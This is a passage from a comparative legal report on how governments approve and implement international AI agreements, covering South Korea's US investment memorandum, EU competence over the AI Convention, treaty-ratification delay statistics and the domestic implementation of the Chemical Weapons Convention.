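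These rules apply only to binding agreements, so governments can avoid them by keeping an agreement non-binding. In 2001 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a claim that the Bundestag should have voted on NATO's 1999 strategic concept, which greatly widened the alliance's tasks. The judges held that the document did not amend the NATO treaty, so Article 59(2) did not apply.

South Korea had a similar dispute with far more money at stake. In November 2025 its government signed a memorandum with the United States, promising $350 billion of investment there in return for lower tariffs. The opposition People Power Party argued that the cost to taxpayers brought the memorandum under Article 60 of the constitution. Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol replied that Article 25 of the memorandum ruled out legally binding rights or obligations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition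 Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*. He argued that a vote would bind Korea but not the United States. He also warned that delay would cost money, as Asia News Network's *Real work begins after South Korea-US fact sheet finalised* reported.

The South Korean government did not have to seek ratification of the memorandum, but it still needed a statute to set up and fund the investments. The United States had agreed to backdate its tariff cut to the first day of the month in which an implementing bill was introduced in the National Assembly. The ruling party introduced the bill on 26 November, so Washington applied the cut from 1 November. The bill was still in committee on 26 January, when President Trump announced that tariffs would go back up from 15 to 25 per cent because the Assembly had not approved the deal. Officials in Seoul answered that the memorandum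 did not link tariffs to the Assembly's timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul says US tariff agreement already in force without legislative passage* (2026). The Assembly passed the act on 12 March, according to Korea Economic Institute's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026). The vote was 226 to 8, with 8 abstentions, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026).

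The opposition had a point that Article 60 of South Korea's constitution is meant to stop ministers from committing huge sums alone. Calling a promise non-binding means little when the other side can punish a breach with tariffs. But the article covers treaties, and the National Assembly kept control of the money because nothing could start until it passed an act. A non-binding AI agreement would likewise avoid the Assembly's consent vote, but any new duty on Korean developers would still come before the Assembly as a bill.

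The United States differs from all these countries because no settled rule determines which route an agreement on a given subject must take. Under Article II of its constitution, the president can ratify a "treaty" only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, rests on an act that both houses pass by ordinary majority, before or after the deal. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers, for example to recognise a foreign government, according to the Congressional Research Service. All three are binding in international law. A non-binding instrument needs no consent, though since 2023 the executive has had to report some of these to Congress. A 2026 draft of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law, posted on The ALI Adviser, describes the boundary of the Senate's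 role as unclear and contested. The president and Congress have mostly worked out that boundary between themselves. The draft also cites a count of agreements from 1946 to 1972, in which 5.5 per cent rested solely on presidential authority and 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute.

### When courts can apply an approved treaty

In most of the nine countries, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the legislature has approved it and the government has ratified and published it. Norway is the exception, since its parliament must approve important treaties and must also legislate before they change domestic law.

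| | Usual form of approval | Force of an approved treaty in domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Vote of the Diet | Above statutes |
| **South Korea** | Consent of the National Assembly | Equal to a statute |
| **Germany** | Federal act | Equal to a federal statute |
| **France** | Act of parliament | Above statutes |
| **Netherlands** | Act, or 30 days without objection | Above statutes, for clauses that can bind everyone |
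| **Switzerland** | Decree of the Federal Assembly, with a possible referendum | Usually above statutes |
| **Norway** | Consent of the Storting | None without a statute |
| **South Africa** | Resolution of both houses | Self-executing clauses are law unless they conflict with an act |
| **Kenya** | Parliamentary approval | Part of Kenyan law |

How far a treaty applies without a new statute depends on the clause. The Dutch Supreme Court took a broad view in a 2014 case about smoking. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires its parties to adopt effective measures to protect people from smoke in indoor public places. Dutch law banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones without staff, and a non-smokers' association challenged the exemption. The state argued that the convention let it choose the measures. The court held that the required result was clear enough for judges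 to apply, and set the exemption aside.

This helped the non-smokers because the Netherlands already had a ban, with inspectors and fines to enforce it, and the court only had to remove an exception. If a country had an incident-reporting law that exempted small AI developers, a precise treaty clause might let a court with the same power strike out the exemption. The clause could not help in a country with no reporting law.

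Clauses on penalties also need a statutory basis under the constitutions of Japan and South Korea. According to BIICL and CIL's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan* (2012), Article 31 of Japan's constitution allows criminal penalties only under a procedure established by law. Under Article 73, the cabinet cannot include penalties in its orders unless a statute authorises them. South Korea's constitution allows punishment only as provided by an act, and it requires an act for restrictions on citizens' freedoms, including the freedom to choose an occupation. A licensing scheme for AI developers would restrict that freedom, so it would need an act.

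An approved treaty might itself count as the required law. South Korea's Constitutional Court accepted this in a 1998 customs case, reasoning that a properly concluded treaty has the force of a statute and can therefore create an offence or increase a penalty. In theory, the National Assembly could approve an AI treaty that fully defined a crime and fixed the sentence. Negotiators hardly ever write such clauses, because every party would have to accept the same sentence despite very different criminal laws. They usually leave each state to set its own penalties, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to set up its own licensing office. Courts can therefore rarely apply penalty or licensing clauses directly.

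### Does approval save time later?

For tax treaties, approval rules slow a state only at the start. Members debate the treaty once, and judges and officials can then apply it, whereas a dualist government that signs quickly must still ask parliament for a statute. An AI agreement could gain in the same way from a clause that gave people a precise right, such as a right to know that an AI system had rejected their loan application. A Dutch or French court could apply that clause against a public authority, and perhaps against a bank, without further legislation.

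When an agreement imposes duties on developers, legislative approval usually doesn't remove the need for a separate implementing act. Like the Netherlands, Germany passed two acts for the Chemical Weapons Convention, one in July 1994 to approve it and one in August to implement it. Germany still ratified that August, 13 months before Canada, which needed only an implementing act. Both countries had to draft controls on industry, which was the slow part.

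Some countries combine approval of a treaty with the changes to domestic law that it requires. Article 141a of the Swiss constitution lets the Federal Assembly include the necessary changes to federal law in the decree that approves a treaty, so that voters face at most one referendum. Norwegian governments often send the Storting a single proposal containing both the bill and the request for consent. They did this in 2018, when Norway adopted the EU's data protection regulation, which is about as demanding for companies as a strict AI agreement would be.

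Even when a government combines the votes on a treaty and its implementing act, one can be harder to win than the other. In Japan, if the upper house rejects a treaty or fails to act on it within 30 days, the lower house's approval stands. The cabinet relied on this rule in May 2009 to win approval of an agreement on moving American marines to Guam after the upper house had rejected it. But if the upper house rejects an ordinary bill, the lower house can pass it only with a two-thirds majority. A Japanese cabinet without control of the upper house could therefore win approval for an AI treaty but fail to pass the act needed to carry it out.

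Approval can also take years when a treaty divides the country. South Korea signed its free trade agreement with the United States in 2007, but the National Assembly did not consent until 22 November 2011, after the two governments had renegotiated parts of it. A lawyer then challenged the agreement for altering the scope of legislative power, and the Constitutional Court of Korea did not dismiss the complaint until 2013 (*Korea-U.S. FTA and the Right to National Referendum*).

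In Japan and Germany, an agreement that stays within existing law and budgets does not need the legislature's approval. The Japanese cabinet can conclude a technical agreement on AI testing as soon as ministers approve it, and the German government can do the same with an administrative agreement. A country with strict approval rules may therefore be able to join such an agreement before Britain, whose 21-day wait applies to nearly every treaty that needs ratification, however minor.

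## How the European Union and its member states divide the power to join

Whether an EU member state can join an AI agreement itself depends on how much of the subject EU law already covers. In May 2026 the EU joined the AI Convention, which none of its 27 member states has signed. Germany, France and the Netherlands usually submit important treaties to their parliaments, but they could not do so with this one because only the EU, not its member states, could join.

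### When only the EU can make the commitment

The EU has only the powers, called competences, that its member states have given it in its founding treaties. Where the EU has exclusive competence, as in trade policy and customs, only the EU may make binding commitments to countries outside it, so France cannot agree a tariff with Japan. Where competence is shared, as in environmental policy, consumer protection and the single market, member states may act to the extent that the EU has not.

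The founding treaties do not mention AI. The EU regulates it mainly as a single-market matter, because conflicting national rules would make AI systems harder to sell across borders. The single market is a shared competence, but under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU alone may conclude an international agreement on a shared subject if an EU act provides for it, if the EU needs it to exercise an internal power, or if the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The EU relied on the last of these grounds for the AI Convention.

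That ground goes back to a dispute about drivers' working hours, which the EU's highest court decided in a judgment known as ERTA (Court of Justice, 1971). In 1962 five of the six member states signed a European agreement on the work of road transport crews, but too few countries ratified it. Negotiations on a new version began in 1967, and while they were under way, the six adopted a common regulation on driving and rest periods. In March 1970 their ministers decided that each government would join the new agreement separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sued, arguing that only the Community (the EU's predecessor) could join.

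The judges accepted the Commission's principle that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not take on obligations to outside countries that affect those rules, even if they all act together. Otherwise a government could promise its neighbours driving limits that differed from the ones it had to enforce at home. The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had begun before the 1969 regulation and announcing a new division of powers so late might have wrecked them. The Court therefore let the six governments conclude the agreement on the Community's behalf.

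An agreement can affect common rules without contradicting them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) on signing the AI Convention summarises the later case law, under which an agreement affects common rules if EU law already covers most of its subject. Minimum standards are an exception. In 1993 the Court found that member states kept a role in a labour convention on chemicals at work, partly because the relevant EU rules set only a minimum that national law could exceed.

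The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, leaves little room for that exception. Most of its rules are uniform, so member states may not weaken or strengthen them unless the Act allows it, as it does for national laws that give workers more protection.

### How the EU joins an agreement

Article 218 of the TFEU sets out the procedure, which the European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire* (2024) summarises. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, and the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 governments, authorises them and can set instructions for the negotiators. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation with 46 members. Once the text is ready, the Council of the European Union authorises signature. The European Parliament then votes on the text or gives an opinion, depending on the subject, and the Council adopts the decision concluding the agreement.

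The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field, such as the single market, in which Parliament passes laws jointly with the Council. Members can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it. In July 2012 they rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a plurilateral agreement on enforcing intellectual property rights, by 478 votes to 39, and the EU never joined.

The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one government cannot stop the EU from joining. National parliaments do not vote on the agreement. Some subjects, including foreign and security policy, require unanimity.

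### Mixed agreements

Member states may also need to join an agreement that goes beyond the EU's exclusive competence. It is then a mixed agreement, and each state must complete its own procedure, usually a vote in the national parliament.

The leading example is the EU's trade agreement with Singapore. The Commission and Parliament thought the EU could conclude it alone, but the Council and the national governments that took part in the court case disagreed. In *Opinion 2/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the EU had exclusive competence over almost all of the agreement, including services, public procurement, intellectual property, and the labour and environmental commitments attached to trade.

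Only two parts of the EU–Singapore free trade agreement fell outside the EU's exclusive powers. One was portfolio investment, which is investment made without intending to influence how a company is run, because the agreement would not affect any existing EU rules on it. The other was a system that let investors take claims against governments away from national courts, which required the member states' consent. These two parts made the whole agreement mixed, so national and regional parliaments would have had to ratify it along with the European Parliament, according to IISD's *ECJ rules that European Union–Singapore FTA requires ratification by EU member states* (2017).

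The EU split its agreement with Singapore so that the trade part would not need ratification by every member state. The EU concluded that part alone, and it entered into force in November 2019. The investment part became a separate mixed agreement, which member states must also ratify, and it was still not in force five years after the parties signed it in October 2018. The EU's trade agreement with Canada remained mixed and was also delayed. The parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, held up the signing in October 2016, and eight years later ten member states had still not ratified the agreement. Most of it has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the provisions on investment tribunals have not.

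The EU may exercise a shared competence alone if the Council has the necessary majority. The Court explained this in December 2017, in a case that Germany brought over an international rail organisation. In the Singapore case, the Council lacked that majority. Whether an agreement is mixed can therefore be a political choice, and national governments often prefer to join in their own right.

### How the EU joined the AI Convention

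The EU was the only party to the AI Convention from its side, so the whole procedure took place in the EU institutions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the text |
| 28 August 2024 | The Council authorises signature |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs in Vilnius |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes conclusion |
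| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the Convention |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies in Chișinău |

Twenty-four governments voted to authorise signature and three abstained (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2024). Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification.

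An EU-only agreement avoids 27 national ratifications, but the EU's own procedure can still be slow. This agreement took 20 months from signature to ratification, although the EU needed no new law. The Commission waited nine months before proposing that the EU conclude it. The Council asked for Parliament's consent on 29 July 2025, but the responsible committees did not vote until 27 January 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). After the full Parliament had voted, the Council needed only six weeks.

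The argument for exclusive competence depended on the AI Act. When the Council authorised negotiations in 2022, the Act was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and the Commission proposed signing the Convention 13 days later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), on concluding the Convention, compares the two texts. Both define AI systems in line with the OECD definition, cover public bodies and companies, and exclude national security, defence and most research. Because of this overlap, the Commission concluded that joining the Convention might affect common rules, and that only the EU could join.

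The governments accepted that conclusion but worded it more cautiously. The Commission's 2024 draft stated that the Convention's scope "coincides" with EU law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the two coincide "to a large extent", and lists other EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product safety that fill the gaps.

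Although the Convention is a human rights treaty, both institutions chose Article 114 of the TFEU as the legal basis, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market. The Commission reasoned that an agreement's legal basis depends on its main purpose and content, and that the Convention closely matches the AI Act, which rests mainly on Article 114. The choice gave Parliament a vote and allowed the Council to decide by qualified majority. Under Article 19, which covers discrimination, a single government could have blocked the decision.

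Article 3 of the Council's decision requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments do not need to pass laws to carry out the Convention. They still have to give national authorities the powers that the AI Act requires. EU law also binds the member states to the Convention, although they are not parties to it.

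The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, kept by the Dutch government, lists the EU and twenty states as signatories, but none of those states is an EU member. France and Germany are absent because they no longer had the power to join alone, not because they refused to sign.

If the EU joins without its member states, the Convention can enter into force only once at least three of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have ratified it. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU counts towards the five but not the three. Governments also worried about votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that oversees the Convention. The EU will ask for 27 votes. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU, even though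 the EU's competence is exclusive. France stated in 2024 that it would watch closely whether the Commission kept to this plan.

### What the member states keep

National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives the EU no exclusive competence over agreements about them. Under the Council's decision, the Commission must not discuss national security at meetings of the Conference of the Parties. EU governments can cooperate on defence through the EU's foreign and security policy, but the Council generally decides such matters by unanimity.

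Portugal thought the Convention reached into this reserved area. In a statement attached to the 2024 vote, its government pointed out that the exclusion for national security is incomplete, because security agencies must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It argued that matters the AI Act excludes remain a shared competence. The other governments did not adopt this view, but the Council added that it would assess the division of powers separately for each future AI agreement.

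Criminal law also remains largely national. The EU can require member states to punish certain conduct, but national parliaments write the offences, and national police and courts usually enforce them. Because the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement included criminal penalties, the Commission proposed in 2011 that the EU and all its member states join it.

National budgets fund national AI safety institutes, and an EU-only agreement cannot oblige a parliament to create or fund one unless EU law gives the EU power to require it. Research is a special case because, under Article 4(3) of the TFEU, EU research programmes do not stop member states from running their own. A French or German institute can therefore agree to joint research with a foreign partner even where the EU funds similar work.

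### Non-binding instruments

The EU's internal rules also apply to non-binding texts. The Court of Justice's *Council v Commission* (C-660/13, 2016) concerned money that Switzerland gives to poorer EU members in connection with its access to the single market. Switzerland could not accept a binding agreement, so the two sides used a memorandum of understanding. In 2013 the Commission signed an addendum promising Croatia 45 million Swiss francs. It did not ask the Council first, because it considered that the text followed a policy the Council had already set.

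The Court annulled the Commission's decision. The judges held that signing even a non-binding instrument is an act of policy-making, which belongs to the Council. A negotiating mandate is not enough to authorize signing, because the final content cannot be known when talks begin. To avoid harming relations with Switzerland, the judges kept the addendum in effect until a new decision could replace the annulled one.

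In the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council's lawyers read the ruling broadly, concluding that the Commission needs approval both to open talks and to sign, including for texts with many participants. The judgment is clearer about signing than about opening talks. According to the EU's own account of its practice, the Council must endorse a non-binding instrument and Parliament has no role. Commission departments may sign "administrative arrangements" on their own if these concern only their executive work. The Commission's AI Office could therefore agree to exchange test methods with a foreign institute more easily than the EU could sign a declaration on AI policy.

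Member states may also sign non-binding texts in fields that EU law covers, because Article 3(2) concerns international agreements and a declaration creates no obligation that could conflict with EU rules. In energy, for example, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) would have set up an exchange of information about member states' non-binding instruments with other countries, on the assumption that governments would keep signing them.

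Member states' duty of loyal cooperation with the EU limits what they can do independently. In 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that a chemical be added to an international ban while the EU was still working out its position, and in 2010 the Court found that it had breached this duty. By the same reasoning, a member state could endorse voluntary testing of frontier models in a declaration, but it would risk breaching the duty if it promised to support rules that contradicted the AI Act.

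### Would an AI safety agreement be EU-only or mixed?

Whether the EU, its member states, or both can join depends on the agreement's clauses. The Court has not ruled on an AI agreement, so the table gives the most likely result for each type of clause.

| Clause | Who would probably have to join |
|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting for models on the EU market | The EU alone |
| Exchange of information between regulators about those models | The EU alone |
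| Licences for training, or limits on models before release | The EU alone if the Council agrees; otherwise mixed |
| Criminal penalties | The EU and its member states |
| Testing of military or intelligence systems | The member states |
| Joint research between safety institutes | The member states, the EU or both |
| Payments to a joint testing centre | Whoever makes the payment |

The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, so a binding commitment on either subject would affect common rules. Clauses on information exchange would probably be treated the same way, because in the Singapore case the Court treated rules on notification, verification and cooperation as part of the subject they supported.

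Training licences are harder to classify. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which supports Portugal's argument that power over such matters remains shared. The Commission could reply that a training licence determines which models can reach the market. Even if Portugal were right, the Council could let the EU join alone, provided enough governments agreed.

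Negotiators who want the EU to join quickly should therefore put criminal penalties and military testing in a separate agreement for the states that want them, much as the EU did with investment in the Singapore case. They should also compare each duty on companies with the AI Act. If the agreement requires no more than the Act does, the EU needs no new legislation. If it requires more, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, and the original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

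France and Germany would not hold national votes on joining an EU-only agreement, but they also could not join before the EU did. This would apply to a binding agreement on testing commercial models, even if either country's parliament supported it unanimously. Once the EU joined, all 27 member states would be bound at the same time.

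## What statistics say about how domestic rules affect speed

A constitution can establish whether parliament must vote on an agreement, but not how many months the vote is likely to add. Political scientists have estimated that delay by comparing hundreds or thousands of treaties. Their work is almost entirely about parliamentary approval, and there is little comparable evidence on how long implementing acts take.

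Estimating how domestic rules affect speed requires a record of those rules. Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, compiled one for 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, covering how each country makes treaties and what force they have in its domestic law. To measure the effect on speed, researchers have to match each country's rules with the dates on which its government signed or ratified particular treaties. Two pairs of researchers have done this, one for investment treaties and one for environmental treaties, both using a classification of constitutions that the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway published in 2008.

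### Investment treaties

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. In each treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors. The texts are very similar, so differences in how long they took to enter into force are more likely to come from the countries than from the treaties' terms. About half entered into force within two years of signature, but by 2007 more than a fifth still had not, including one that France and Chad signed in 1960.

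Haftel and Thompson scored each country's approval rule from 0 to 3. A country scores 0 if the government can ratify alone, as in Israel, and 1 if one chamber must approve by simple majority, as in Greece. It scores 2 if both chambers must approve, as in Argentina, and 3 if any chamber needs more than a simple majority, as in the United States. Few governments systematically report when they ratify, so Haftel and Thompson had only the date each treaty entered into force. They gave each treaty the higher of its two countries' scores, assuming that the country with the harder procedure determines the timing.

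They then estimated how the score relates to the hazard, which is the chance that a treaty still waiting at the start of a month enters into force during that month. In their baseline model, which controls for wealth, alliances, investment flows and other differences between countries, the hazard is multiplied by 0.421 when the score rises by one. This multiplier is called the hazard ratio.

If 10 per cent of waiting treaties enter into force each month when neither country needs legislative approval, a ratio of 0.421 lowers this to 4.2 per cent when one chamber must approve and, applied twice, to 1.8 per cent when two must. The 10 per cent is illustrative, and the table assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout the wait.

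| Share of treaties in force after | No legislative approval | One chamber | Two chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 72% | 40% | 19% |
| **2 years** | 92% | 64% | 35% |
| **5 years** | Almost 100% | 92% | 66% |

Haftel and Thompson similarly predict that almost all treaties with a score of 0, where both governments can ratify alone, will be in force within five years, but only about half of those with a score of 2. The average score was 1.66, so treaties with a score of 0 must have been uncommon, and the prediction for them rests on few cases.

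The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In four other versions of the model that include the approval score, the ratio ranges from 0.289 to 0.808. Starting from the same 10 per cent, between 30 and 64 per cent of one-chamber treaties would be in force after a year. The paper also allows some effects to change as the wait goes on. That may be why it reports that a rise of 0.6 in the score (one standard deviation) cuts the predicted hazard by 27 per cent, while a constant ratio of 0.421 would cut it by about 40 per cent.

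Politics also made a large difference. The model predicted that about 90 per cent of treaties would be in force within five years if at least one of the two governments was left-wing, and 60 per cent otherwise, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. Strict rules do not always lead to delay. Japan, where the Diet must approve important treaties, brought all 15 of its investment treaties into force, while Brazil signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none.

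Countries with a common law system, the British legal tradition, ratified faster even after the authors allowed for approval rules. They had expected the opposite. They tentatively suggest that such countries are slower to sign treaties but more likely to go through with those they sign.

### Environmental treaties

*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) covers about 160 countries and 220 treaties between 1950 and 2000. Spilker and Koubi recorded whether each country ratified each treaty in each year, stopping once it had. They used the resulting 538,036 observations to estimate the odds of ratification in any one year.

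In one statistical study, requiring ordinary legislative approval made no significant difference to how quickly countries ratified. Requiring a supermajority did, and the estimate implies that it lowers the yearly odds of ratification by about a third. This result was not due only to the United States, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A prime minister with a majority in parliament can usually win a simple vote, so requiring one may delay joining by some months without changing whether the country joins. Haftel and Thompson counted months from signature and could detect a delay of that size. Spilker and Koubi counted years from the date a treaty opened to members, including years in which a government had not yet decided whether it wanted to join, so a few months in committee would hardly affect their results.

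The odds of ratifying a "hard" treaty in a given year were also almost 24 per cent lower than for a soft one. Spilker and Koubi called a treaty hard if it had at least two of three features: specific targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. The UN climate convention has only a dispute procedure, so it counts as soft, while the Kyoto Protocol has all three features. By this definition, an AI agreement would be hard if it required tests above a set level of computing power and created a body to check compliance.

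This is the closest either study comes to addressing whether a country needs a new statute, because a treaty with exact targets often requires a change in the law. It is only a rough guide, because the need for one also depends on the country's existing law.

Countries were also more likely to ratify a treaty if it offered technical or financial help, or once others in their region had ratified it. The first few members of an AI agreement might therefore lead their neighbours to join, although neighbouring countries may ratify the same treaties because they have similar interests.

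### Mixed agreements of the European Union

There is little statistical evidence on mixed agreements. Most of what researchers know about delays in ratifying them comes from single cases, especially the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Hurrelmann (2023) attributes that delay partly to governments that are divided over the agreement or lack a clear majority in parliament, and does not rule out that the agreement will never fully enter into force.

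Needing many ratifications can itself delay an agreement. If each of 27 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within five years, and the chances were independent, the chance of all 27 doing so would be only about 25 per cent. Parliaments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a 95 per cent chance is generous for a disputed agreement.

### How selection affects the estimates

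A government that expects to lose the vote at home may never sign an agreement. An American official told Haftel and Thompson that the United States hesitates to open talks with countries that might be unable to ratify. The treaties in their data are therefore mostly ones that both governments thought they could get approved, and strict approval rules may obstruct agreements more than the delays suggest. They checked whether this affected their results by estimating signature and ratification together, and the results were largely the same.

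Selection also makes undemanding agreements look successful. A convention requiring a yearly report might attract 150 states and one requiring members to license factories only 30, yet the second may change far more. Choosing a design for an AI agreement by counting ratifications would therefore tend to favour the least demanding text.

Another weakness is that both studies give each country a single score, although approval rules often depend on an agreement's content, as in Japan. Spilker and Koubi also applied 2007 constitutions to ratifications as far back as 1950. They argue that these rules rarely change, and their main results held when they left out the transition countries, which were the most likely to have changed their constitutions.

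None of these datasets covers AI. Investment treaties often need no new statute, but an agreement on mandatory testing of AI models usually would. The delays Haftel and Thompson measured are therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a forecast for such an agreement.

### Agreements missing from the treaty data

Governments also make many agreements that never go through ratification, and the United States has the best records of them. *The Improvised Implementation of Executive Agreements* (Claussen, 2022) examines how American agencies carry out more than 3,000 binding agreements that they concluded under powers Congress had already given them. Agencies usually carry them out without returning to Congress. After an agreement with Taiwan on organic food, for instance, the Department of Agriculture posted the text online and sent its staff a memorandum, and border inspectors began to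 accept Taiwanese organic labels. This method is quick, but it can leave companies and courts unsure whether an agreement overrides an existing rule.

Non-binding agreements are harder to count because, until recently, no law required the executive to report them to Congress or publish them. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) searched public archives, sent 23 freedom-of-information requests to federal agencies, and sued the three least responsive departments, State, Defense and Homeland Security. They collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies, but they had still not received some documents when they finished.

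Of the formal agreements, 57 per cent covered cooperation between regulators and 53 per cent covered the exchange of information. Inspections and joint research each appeared in 20 per cent. Much of this is the kind of work that AI safety institutes do together.

One study concludes that the use of non-binding agreements has grown, but its own count is weak evidence of a trend because agencies keep poorer records of older documents. The fall in formal treaties is better documented. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and President Obama sent about five.

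The interviews help explain why agencies like non-binding agreements. An official at the US nuclear regulator said that partner agencies in Canada, Australia and India cannot conclude binding agreements themselves. Passing an agreement up to a higher level of government can take years. Agencies still want binding terms for some purposes. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration requires them whenever an agreement involves exchanging money or staff.

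Even agreements that a partner considers binding may go unreported. Bradley and colleagues cite a study by Guillermo Garcia Sanchez, who used Mexican freedom-of-information requests to find 1,832 agreements between the United States and Mexico from 2000 to 2021. Only about 300 of these involved the federal government, and the executive had reported 67 to Congress, roughly a fifth of the federal agreements. The US government may have considered many of the others non-binding, in which case it had no duty to report them.

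Congress changed the rules in a defence act of December 2022. Since 19 September 2023, the executive has had to report and publish non-binding agreements that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy. It must also report any other such agreement that the chair or the senior opposition member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The law exempts several categories, including military matters and some foreign aid. An American agency's memorandum with a foreign AI institute on sharing test methods might not count as significant, so Congress might never receive it unless one of those members knew to ask for it.

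## How earlier technology agreements became domestic law

Earlier technology agreements provide some of the evidence on implementing acts that is missing from the ratification statistics. The four in the table cover chemicals, computer crime, exports with military uses and supply chains.

| | Binding? | What companies and individuals must do | Who needed a new statute | Opened or agreed | In force |
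|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Yes | Avoid banned activities, declare certain chemicals, admit inspectors | Nearly every party | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| **Budapest Convention on Cybercrime** | Yes | Obey new criminal laws, preserve and hand over data when ordered | Many parties, to differing degrees | 23 November 2001 | 1 July 2004 |
| **Wassenaar Arrangement** | No | Get a licence to export listed goods, under national law | Few, because most members already had licensing acts | 1996 | Not applicable |
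| **Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement** | Yes | Nothing | Probably none of the first five parties | 14 November 2023 | 24 February 2024 |

The last column gives the date on which each agreement took effect for its first members. Some countries joined many years later.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also go into ordinary products such as pesticides and inks, so the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry as well as governments. *CWC Text Excerpts*, published by the American non-profit organisation NTI, reproduces the main articles. Article VI requires each party to declare relevant chemicals and factories every year and to give international inspectors access. Article VII requires each party to enact bans and criminal penalties that also cover its own citizens anywhere in the world.

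A government needs information from companies to meet these duties. Britain must send a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, within 90 days of the end of each year. The declarations draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If a company refused to answer and no statute compelled it to, Britain could not complete its declaration.

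Monist countries still had to do most of this work. In OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001), the organisation's lawyers accepted that a monist state might need no separate act if its penal code and customs rules already covered the convention. But they expected most countries to need specific legislation to enact the bans, set the penalties and apply them to citizens abroad. The organisation's director-general had already described the convention as "not self-executing" in OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998).

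The preamble to the Dutch government's *Uitvoeringswet verdrag chemische wapens* (1995), the bill to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives another reason for a statute in the monist Netherlands. It cites Article 12 of the Dutch constitution, which lets officials enter a home without the occupant's consent only where a statute provides for it. The House of Representatives debated this bill together with the one approving the convention. The resulting act also lets ministers exempt medical and research uses from the ban, according to a summary by FAO, the United Nations food agency, which runs a database of national laws.

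Only some governments passed implementing laws before they ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table combines ratification dates from OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) with the dates of four implementing acts.

| | Implementing act | Ratification | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | 25 February 1994 | 6 May 1994 | Act ten weeks before ratification |
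| **Netherlands** | 8 June 1995 | 30 June 1995 | Act three weeks before ratification |
| **United States** | 21 October 1998 | 25 April 1997 | Act 18 months after ratification |
| **India** | 26 August 2000 | 3 September 1996 | Act almost four years after ratification |

The United States was slow both to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention and to pass the laws implementing it. Supporters postponed a Senate vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure of winning it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Senate consented in April 1997, days before the convention entered into force. Congress then took another 18 months to pass the implementing measures, as part of a $500 billion spending package. The delay produced a statute that was weaker than the treaty. Experts noted that it gave the government room to refuse short-notice inspections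 of chemical plants on national security grounds, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998).

India's government had the power to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention without parliament, and did so. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Government of India, 2000) came more than three years after the convention became binding on the country. Fiji ratified six days after signing, which can hardly have left time to pass an act first.

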